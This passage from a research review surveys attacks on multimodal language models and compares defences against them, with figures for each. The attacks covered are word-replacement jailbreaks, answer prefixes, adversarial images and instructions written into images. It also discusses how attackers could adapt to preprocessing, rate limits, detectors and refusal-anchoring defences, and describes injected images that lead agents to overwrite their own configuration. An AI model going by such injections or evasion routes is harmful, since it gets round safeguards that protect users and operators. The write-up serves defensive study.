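| Qwen3-VL-235B | 30.6% | 51.5% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 36.8% | 58.1% | 39.0% |

Azulay and colleagues don't report separately how often the models recovered a replaced word. A request succeeds only if the model works out what is missing and then complies, so

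p(success) = p(recovers the meaning) × p(complies, given that it recovers the meaning)

The success rate is therefore a lower limit on the share of requests whose meaning the model recovered. Qwen3-VL-32B must have recovered the meaning at least once for about 58% of the requests, and possibly for many more. Claude Haiku 4.5's 12.9% success rate could mean that it seldom worked out the words, or that it usually did and then refused.

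Some requests also depended on several words, so the success rate for whole requests is an even poorer measure of how well a model recovers a single word. If a question refers to four edited book covers and a model recovers each missing word 80% of the time, it recovers all four only 41% of the time.

The judges' ratings suggest that recovery often failed, at least on the two Qwen models. In the replacement tests, 45% to 64% of these models' answers were misunderstandings, such as descriptions of the picture or answers about something unrelated. Azulay and colleagues warn that such attacks may work better as models improve at visual reasoning. It's unclear how complete the successful answers were, because success means only full compliance in the paper's main text but includes partial compliance in its appendix.

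Images worked better than sentences on four of the six models. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using images, because a famous book cover and a few sentences provide different clues, and a model may have memorized the cover.

A related test on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, gives more direct evidence of recovery. Azulay and colleagues replaced an object in each of 20 pictures and left the surroundings alone, much as someone might swap the goldfish in a fishbowl for a carrot. They then used the model's weights to estimate which words were most probable at each layer. Words for the missing object stayed probable in the middle and later layers, while words for the visible object became much less probable there and rose again only at the last layer. So a model might answer "carrot" even though "fish" was prominent earlier in its processing, and an attacker with text-only access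 would see only "carrot". The researchers call this work preliminary.

Anyone with text-only access could measure how often a model recovers a missing word by showing it harmless edited book covers, asking for the word and counting correct answers. Including invented covers, which no model could have seen in training, would help separate inference from memory.

A placeholder helps mainly when the attacker wants to keep a word out of the input. It doesn't by itself make the model more likely to produce a chosen answer. An attacker who wants the model to describe a dog as a fish, for example, gains little from a placeholder, because writing "fish" in the image is simpler and leaves nothing to infer.

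### How a placeholder differs from an answer prefix

A placeholder changes the input, while an answer prefix adds to the answer already begun. If c* is a prompt that contains a placeholder, the model draws its first token from

p(y₁ | x′, c*)

and has to generate the whole answer. It can still open with "This is a dog", ask what X means or refuse, while a model given a prefix can only continue from it. An interface that rejects prefixes will still accept placeholders, because they are ordinary text or pictures in the user's request.

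Several attacks try to get the effect of a prefix through the input. The string in CrossInject and the image in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* are meant to make a cooperative opening more probable, and Chen and colleagues put a request for an opening in the image. In all three, the model still has to generate the opening.

### Comparing the three kinds of access

No published study appears to compare text-only access, answer prefixes and placeholder context on the same multimodal models, so any comparison has to draw on separate studies. Jain and colleagues' black-box category includes both an attacker who knows the system prompt and one who has to guess it, because neither can access the model's internals.

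The closest single study is *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs*, by Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind CrossInject). To save queries, their attack estimates next-token probabilities only at selected points in the answer. But it combines repeated sampling with prefixes instead of comparing the two, and it targets text models.

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were used both in the prefix tests of Brůna and colleagues and in the tests of replaced words. With one attempt per request, a standard answer prefix got past Gemini's refusals 78% of the time, compared with 14.9% for words replaced in pictures. On Claude, the prefix succeeded 1% of the time and replaced words 3.6%. The studies used different requests and judges, and the prefix tests had no images. These differences probably can't account for the whole gap on Gemini, but the gap on Claude is too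 small to rank the two methods. Neither result shows which method would do more to make a model misdescribe a photograph.

A direct comparison could use one set of altered dog photographs and one model that accepts prefixes. Researchers could prepare the photographs with the real system prompt, a guessed one or none, then test each version with and without a neutral opening for the answer. The photographs prepared without a system prompt would also supply the control that the CrossInject tests lack.

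## Which defences reduce success, and at what cost?

Every attack on a multimodal model depends on a condition that a defender can try to remove. Altered pixels must survive until the image reaches the encoder. A query-based search needs the model's answers to many similar images. A written instruction works only if the model treats it as a command, and an answer prefix needs an interface that accepts one. Most defences interfere with just one of these conditions, and most also inconvenience legitimate users.

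### Processing the image

A service can smooth, compress or partly redraw every image before the model receives it. This removes some of the fine detail that altered images rely on. Ai and colleagues applied four kinds of processing to finished HardPatch images and measured how similar the model's answers remained to the target answer, "Unknown". The figures below are averages over three tasks on ImageNet pictures.

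| Image | BLIP-2 | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.450 | 0.457 | 0.447 |
| Attacked, no defence | 0.835 | 0.859 | 0.831 |
| Attacked, colour distortion | 0.777 | 0.794 | 0.770 |
| Attacked, smoothing | 0.748 | 0.756 | 0.772 |
| Attacked, JPEG compression | 0.762 | 0.748 | 0.756 |
| Attacked, patch diffusion | 0.725 | 0.713 | 0.709 |

Patch diffusion (presumably repainting parts of the picture with an image generator) worked best, but it removed only about a third of what the attack added. In a separate test on MS-COCO pictures, random rotation lowered the average across four models from 0.845 to 0.789.

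Ai and colleagues conclude that HardPatch is robust to these defences. However, every average similarity with processing is below 0.8, the level HardPatch requires for success. Because the search ends soon after an answer passes 0.8, many finished images probably score only slightly above that. A small loss of similarity could therefore turn many successes into failures, though the averages don't show how many.

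They also don't show how the processing affects answers about clean images. Smoothing leaves a dog in a photograph recognisable but can make the small print on a receipt unreadable, which matters for the scanned documents in *Repeat-After-Me*. When Chen and colleagues halved the resolution of their images and enlarged them again, written injections succeeded in 4% of tool-call tasks on GPT-5.5, down from 47%, but the same blur can hide text that the user wants the model to read.

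### Attackers who know about the defence

In both tests, the researchers prepared the images without the defence and then switched it on. They searched for an image x′ with M(x′, c) ∈ G, then checked whether M(D(x′), c) ∈ G as well, where D is the defence's processing. An attacker facing a real service would search for an image that meets the second condition from the start.

An attacker with text-only access doesn't need to know how D processes the image, because every answer already comes from the processed version. If a service compresses all uploads, HardPatch would keep the changes that still work after compression. An attacker who uses surrogate models can add compression or blur to the random crops that M-Attack already applies.

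Attackers who write instructions in an image might offset much of the effect of halving its resolution by doubling the size of the letters. In Chen and colleagues' tests, injections succeeded on GPT-5.5 in 5% of tasks with letters 8 pixels high and 43% with letters 16 pixels high.

Random processing is harder for an attacker to adapt to, because a change that works at one rotation may fail at the next. The attacker can test each change under several rotations and average the results, but using five rotations per change would raise the number of queries HardPatch needs per image from at least 20,000 to about 100,000.

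A defence that works against ready-made attacks can fail against attacks tailored to the defended model. In *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested VLGuard, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests that come with images. On two LLaVA models, VLGuard cut the average success rate of a ready-made attack from 43% to 1%. Against an attack that used the defended models' own weights to alter the image, it cut the average only from 67% to 62%, and the success rate on the smaller model rose from 75% to 88%.

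### Watching for searches

An attacker who searches by repeated queries uploads many near-identical images. A service can compute a short fingerprint of each upload, compare it with those of the account's recent uploads and block the account when too many match. Zhang and colleagues suggest this detection against their own attack, along with training models to refuse comparisons that could guide an attacker and restricting models' answers about their confidence. They measured none of these defences.

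Refusing to compare inputs would remove the signal that a comparison-based attack uses. In tests on refusals, GPT-4o mini consistently declined to compare two prompts, which left the attack's search without guidance. But a comparison question can be harmless, such as which of two photographs is less likely to contain a dog. A model could refuse only when the photographs are nearly identical, but that would also turn away a photographer choosing between two shots or an inspector comparing a part with a reference picture. An attacker could still send the two images separately and compare the model's descriptions with a text encoder.

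Rate limits slow an attacker's search, but they also slow legitimate users. At 500 requests a day, the 1,000 comparisons in Zhang and colleagues' attack would take two days, and HardPatch would take at least 40 days for one square of one photograph. A shop that wants descriptions of 20,000 products would also need 40 days.

Attackers can get around per-account limits by opening more accounts. Suppose a service blocks any account that sends more than 100 near-identical images. The comparison attack sends about 2,000 images, so it would need about 20 accounts, while HardPatch would need about 200 accounts. The service could match image fingerprints across all accounts, but it would have to keep records of every customer's images. It would also get many false matches, because different people often upload the same product photograph or news picture.

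Query monitoring cannot stop an attack that sends only one prepared image. Zhang and colleagues' results show roughly how much perfect monitoring could have reduced the success of their untargeted attack. The middle column below counts each photograph on which a search succeeded, whether the search started from the clean photograph or from a transferred image.

| Attacked model | Success with searches | Success with one transferred image |
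|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96.5% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 84.2% | 71.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 59.6% | 49.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 63.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7% | 31.6% |

Blocking every search would have halved the success rate on Claude Opus 4 but barely changed it on GPT-4o mini. The benefit has probably shrunk since, because newer transfer attacks such as O-Attack work much better on Claude models and send no queries during preparation.

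### Detecting altered images

A detector examines each image on its own, so it could in principle catch a prepared image that query monitoring misses. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) describes such a detector. It uses CLIP to score an image's similarity to 70 general phrases in seven groups, such as animals, vehicles and food, and summarises the scores in 43 numbers. Some of these numbers measure how much the scores change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or changed in contrast. A small neural network then uses the numbers to classify the image as altered or unaltered.

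Vashagh and Razavi-Far report most results as ROC-AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen altered image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. The detector scored between 91% and almost 100% when they trained and tested it on the same kind of attack, and between 90% and almost 100% when they trained it on one kind and tested it on four others.

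In one setting, the detector caught 92.85% of altered images and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. That false-alarm rate is high for a busy service. If one image in 1,000 were altered, then out of a million images the detector would catch about 930 of the 1,000 altered ones and flag about 50,000 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged images would be altered. A service could send flagged images for a second check, but blocking them all would reject one clean image in 20.

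The detector's scores dropped when the attacks also tried to evade it. It averaged 79.3% over three attacks on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, which has larger images. In the ordinary tests, it had averaged about 99% on both datasets against the same attacks, with a similar encoder. Four older detectors did worse under the harder conditions, averaging between 65% and 75%. The paper gives no detection rate at 5% false alarms for these harder tests.

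The detector took about 30 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for a simple check of the classifier's confidence. Most of the extra time went into encoding four versions of each image. Using only the original image cut the time to 13 milliseconds but left out the most helpful measurements, which track how the pattern changes. In one test, adding these to the basic measurements raised the detection rate from 74% to 88% at a 5% false-alarm rate.

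All these results come from CLIP-style classifiers, which choose a label from a list, not from models that write answers. The standard attack also sought any wrong label, whereas a targeted transfer attack moves the dog photograph's embedding toward that of a real fish photograph, which may make it harder to detect. The detector computes the similarities to its 70 phrases from the embedding alone, so if the two embeddings matched exactly on its encoder, the similarities would too. Only the changes under shifting and blurring could then reveal the attack, and M-Attack's random crops already favour perturbations that survive such shifts. Testing the detector on images from M-Attack or O-Attack would show how much this matters.

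### Training the model on attacks

Adversarial training trains a model on attacks so that it learns to withstand them. SafeMLLM, a version by Yin and colleagues, alternates between two steps. The first finds changes to the input embeddings that make the model more likely to comply with a harmful request. The second trains the model to refuse despite those changes, while also training it on ordinary questions about images so that it stays useful.

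SafeMLLM was tested in February 2025 on six models that are now old: two sizes each of MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. An attack that altered images using the model's weights succeeded on 64% of requests before SafeMLLM training and 1.5% afterward. The average success rates of five other attacks, which had ranged from 16% to 81%, all fell below 0.5%. Four of the six attacks used the defended model's weights, a much harder test than reusing images prepared for the original model. However, the attack methods were not adapted to SafeMLLM, and one designed against it might do better.

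The training on ordinary questions was essential, because without it the larger models scored poorly by refusing so many harmless requests. GPT-4 Turbo rated their answers to 100 harmless questions from 1 to 10. Including that training raised MiniGPT-4's score from 2.1 to 6.8 and InstructBLIP's from 2.0 to 7.3. Yin and colleagues describe the remaining effect on ordinary users as minimal.

SafeMLLM probably wouldn't stop an altered photograph from making a model call a dog a fish. It trains models to refuse harmful requests, and a question about a pet photograph isn't harmful. It also leaves the image encoder unchanged, so the encoder would still give the altered photograph an embedding close to that of a fish. To get correct descriptions, a developer would have to train the encoder, or the language model that uses its output, on altered pictures paired with the right answers.

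### Instructions written in images

Chen and colleagues tested seven simple defences against their written injections. The table gives the share of tool-call tasks in which the attack still succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| System prompt: treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| System prompt: use tools only if the user asks | 46% | 8% | 18% |
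| JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halve the resolution, then enlarge | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Extracted text, injections filtered out | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Extracted text, unfiltered, between two warnings | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defence brought success close to zero on all three models. The instruction about tools made no measurable difference on GPT-5.5, even though it described the kind of opening the attack requests. Blurring worked far better on GPT-5.5 than on Gemini, which fits the earlier finding that Gemini can follow very faint text.

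In the last three defences, GPT-5 mini first reads the text in the image, and the attacked model receives this text along with the original image. Filtering alone helped least, presumably because the injection was still visible in the image. Adding a warning to the filtered text lowered attack success from 19% to 3% on Claude and from 46% to 16% on Gemini, so the warning seems to matter more than the filter.

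The attacker didn't adapt to any of these defences. The closest thing to an adaptive test is the simulated chat agent, where the warnings were already in place during the search for an injection. Injections that combined text and image still succeeded in at least 90% of tests, so warnings can fail badly against an attacker who can test injections against them beforehand.

Chen and colleagues didn't measure how the defence affects ordinary users. Extracting the text adds a model call for every image. A model that treats all text in images as data might also refuse a user who photographs a recipe and asks for help following it.

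*COMIC* (Oaphy, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more selective check that runs before the model answers. It identifies what the user wants done and to which part of the image, then judges the two together. For example, "translate this" is harmless for a street sign but may not be for a boxed phrase elsewhere in the picture. On four open models, the check lowered the success of one attack on refusals to nearly zero. It blocks requests when it can't identify or read the part of the image the user means, so it may reject harmless requests about blurry pictures. It also looks only for unsafe content, which doesn't include false captions such as one that calls a dog a fish.

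### Limiting what an agent can do

Software outside the model can enforce limits on tool use regardless of what the model writes, whereas a system prompt is only an instruction that the model may fail to follow. Once an agent has read an image from an untrusted source, the software could disable tools that send messages, delete files or spend money, or require the user to approve each such action. It could also fix the permitted actions before the agent opens the image. For example, if the user asked only for the date on a form, the agent doesn't need to call any tools, and the software can reject any call it attempts.

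The limits should also cover the agent's own settings. In the simulated chat agent, the attacker tried to make the model overwrite a file that the software loads into the system prompt each time it starts, so a single successful image could affect later conversations that don't contain it. Chen and colleagues reproduced the attack on a real agent. Letting only the owner edit such files would block this route without affecting most everyday tasks.

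Asking for approval is more inconvenient when an agent has to read an image and then act on it, as many useful tasks require. For example, an agent that pays a scanned bill has to take the amount and the account number from the image, and asking the user to approve every payment removes much of the convenience. Users who see many such requests may also start to approve them without reading.

Limits on actions don't make the model's answers more accurate. If the user asks an agent to tag a photograph, the tagging tool has to stay available, and the agent can still tag an altered dog photograph "fish". Chen and colleagues tested tool restrictions only as instructions in the system prompt, so their results don't show how effective enforced limits are.

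### Removing prefixes or resisting them

A provider can reject any request that supplies the start of the answer. Attackers then can't set any of the answer's tokens through that interface, however well they adapt, but another interface to the same model may still allow this. Customers lose some control over the answer's format, which structured outputs only partly restore.

This can't protect an open-weight model on someone else's computer, because whoever runs the model controls the whole token sequence.

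A provider can keep letting users supply prefixes if the model itself resists attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, accepted prefixes but almost never complied with harmful requests. Yang, Zhao and Li (*J-Anchor*, November 2026) published a method that adds such resistance while a model is running, without retraining it. They found that as a model processes a cooperative opening, its internal signs of refusal fade faster than its signs of having recognised a harmful request, which remain detectable.

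J-Anchor records both signals just before the answer begins, when the attacker's words haven't yet affected them. If R is the refusal signal at that point and H the harmfulness signal, it sets a target of

ρ × max(R, H)

where ρ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. At each token of the prefix, it strengthens any part of the refusal signal that is below the target. It continues during the rest of the answer, but only when the signal falls below its original level. A gate switches the method off for requests that look harmless at the start.

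Yang and colleagues tested the defence J-Anchor on four small open models with three sets of harmful requests. It reduced the success rate of a short prefix from 54–89% to at most 5%, and that of 500-token prefixes from 82–94% to at most 11.5%.

The measured increase in refusals of harmless requests depends on which model judges the answers. With the main judge, J-Anchor raised the refusal rate by at most 5.3 percentage points. With a second judge, the increase on Gemma 4 was larger, from 3.0% to 11.7% on one set of harmless requests. The choice of judge also changes how J-Anchor compares with ADA-LP, a rival defence that uses a trained detector. When ADA-LP was applied to Gemma 4, the main judge classified 60% to 68% of answers to harmless requests as refusals, far more than with J-Anchor. The second judge classified only 9% to 13% as refusals, slightly fewer than with J-Anchor.

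Accuracy on mathematics problems changed by at most three points in either direction, which could be due to chance in sets of 100 problems. The gate was responsible for much of this stability. Without it, accuracy on the harder set fell from 87% to 43% on Qwen3.5-4B.

In one test, an attacker adapted to the defended model's replies over several turns, then added a 500-token prefix. The defence reduced the attack's success on Qwen3.5-4B from 89% to 14%. The gate never switched on in 16 of the 100 conversations, and 13 of those ended in a harmful answer, compared with one of the other 84. An attacker who knew about the gate would therefore try to keep it off, but Yang and colleagues didn't test an attack designed to do that.

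J-Anchor suits a company that hosts an open model and wants to let customers supply prefixes. It can't restrain people who run the model themselves, because they can leave it out. Training is part of the weights, so they can't simply leave it out, but they can retrain the model or download a version that someone else has edited to remove refusals. J-Anchor would also be unlikely to act on a prefix that calls a dog a fish, because its gate checks for harmful requests.

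### The defences compared

| Defence | Attack addressed | Measured effect | Cost to ordinary users | Tested against an adapting attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, JPEG compression, patch diffusion | HardPatch | Similarity on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 0.831 to 0.772, 0.756 and 0.709 | Loss of detail; not measured | No |
| Halving the resolution, then enlarging | Written instructions | 47% to 4% on GPT-5.5; 85% to 57% on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Small print becomes harder to read; not measured | No |
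| Query monitoring, refusing comparisons, rate limits | Searches by query | Not measured | Blocks some genuine comparisons; slows large jobs | No |
| Response-profile detector | Altered images sent to CLIP-style classifiers | Caught 92.85% in one setting | 5% false alarms in that setting; about 30 milliseconds per image | Yes; average ROC-AUC was 79.3% and 83.8% |
| SafeMLLM training | Attacks on refusals | 64% to 1.5% for one image attack | Described as minimal | Partly; existing attacks used the defended model's weights |
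| Extracted text between warnings | Written instructions | 47% to 21% on GPT-5.5; 85% to 5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro | An extra model call per image; effect on answers not measured | No |
| Enforced limits on agents | Harmful actions after reading an image | Not measured | More approvals; some tasks blocked | No |
| Removing prefilling | Answer prefixes | Blocks them on that interface | Less control over format | Not needed on that interface; others may remain open |
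| J-Anchor | Answer prefixes used against refusals | At most 5% success for short prefixes and 11.5% for long ones | Up to 5.3 or 8.7 points more refusals of harmless requests, depending on the judge | Partly; one attack over several turns |
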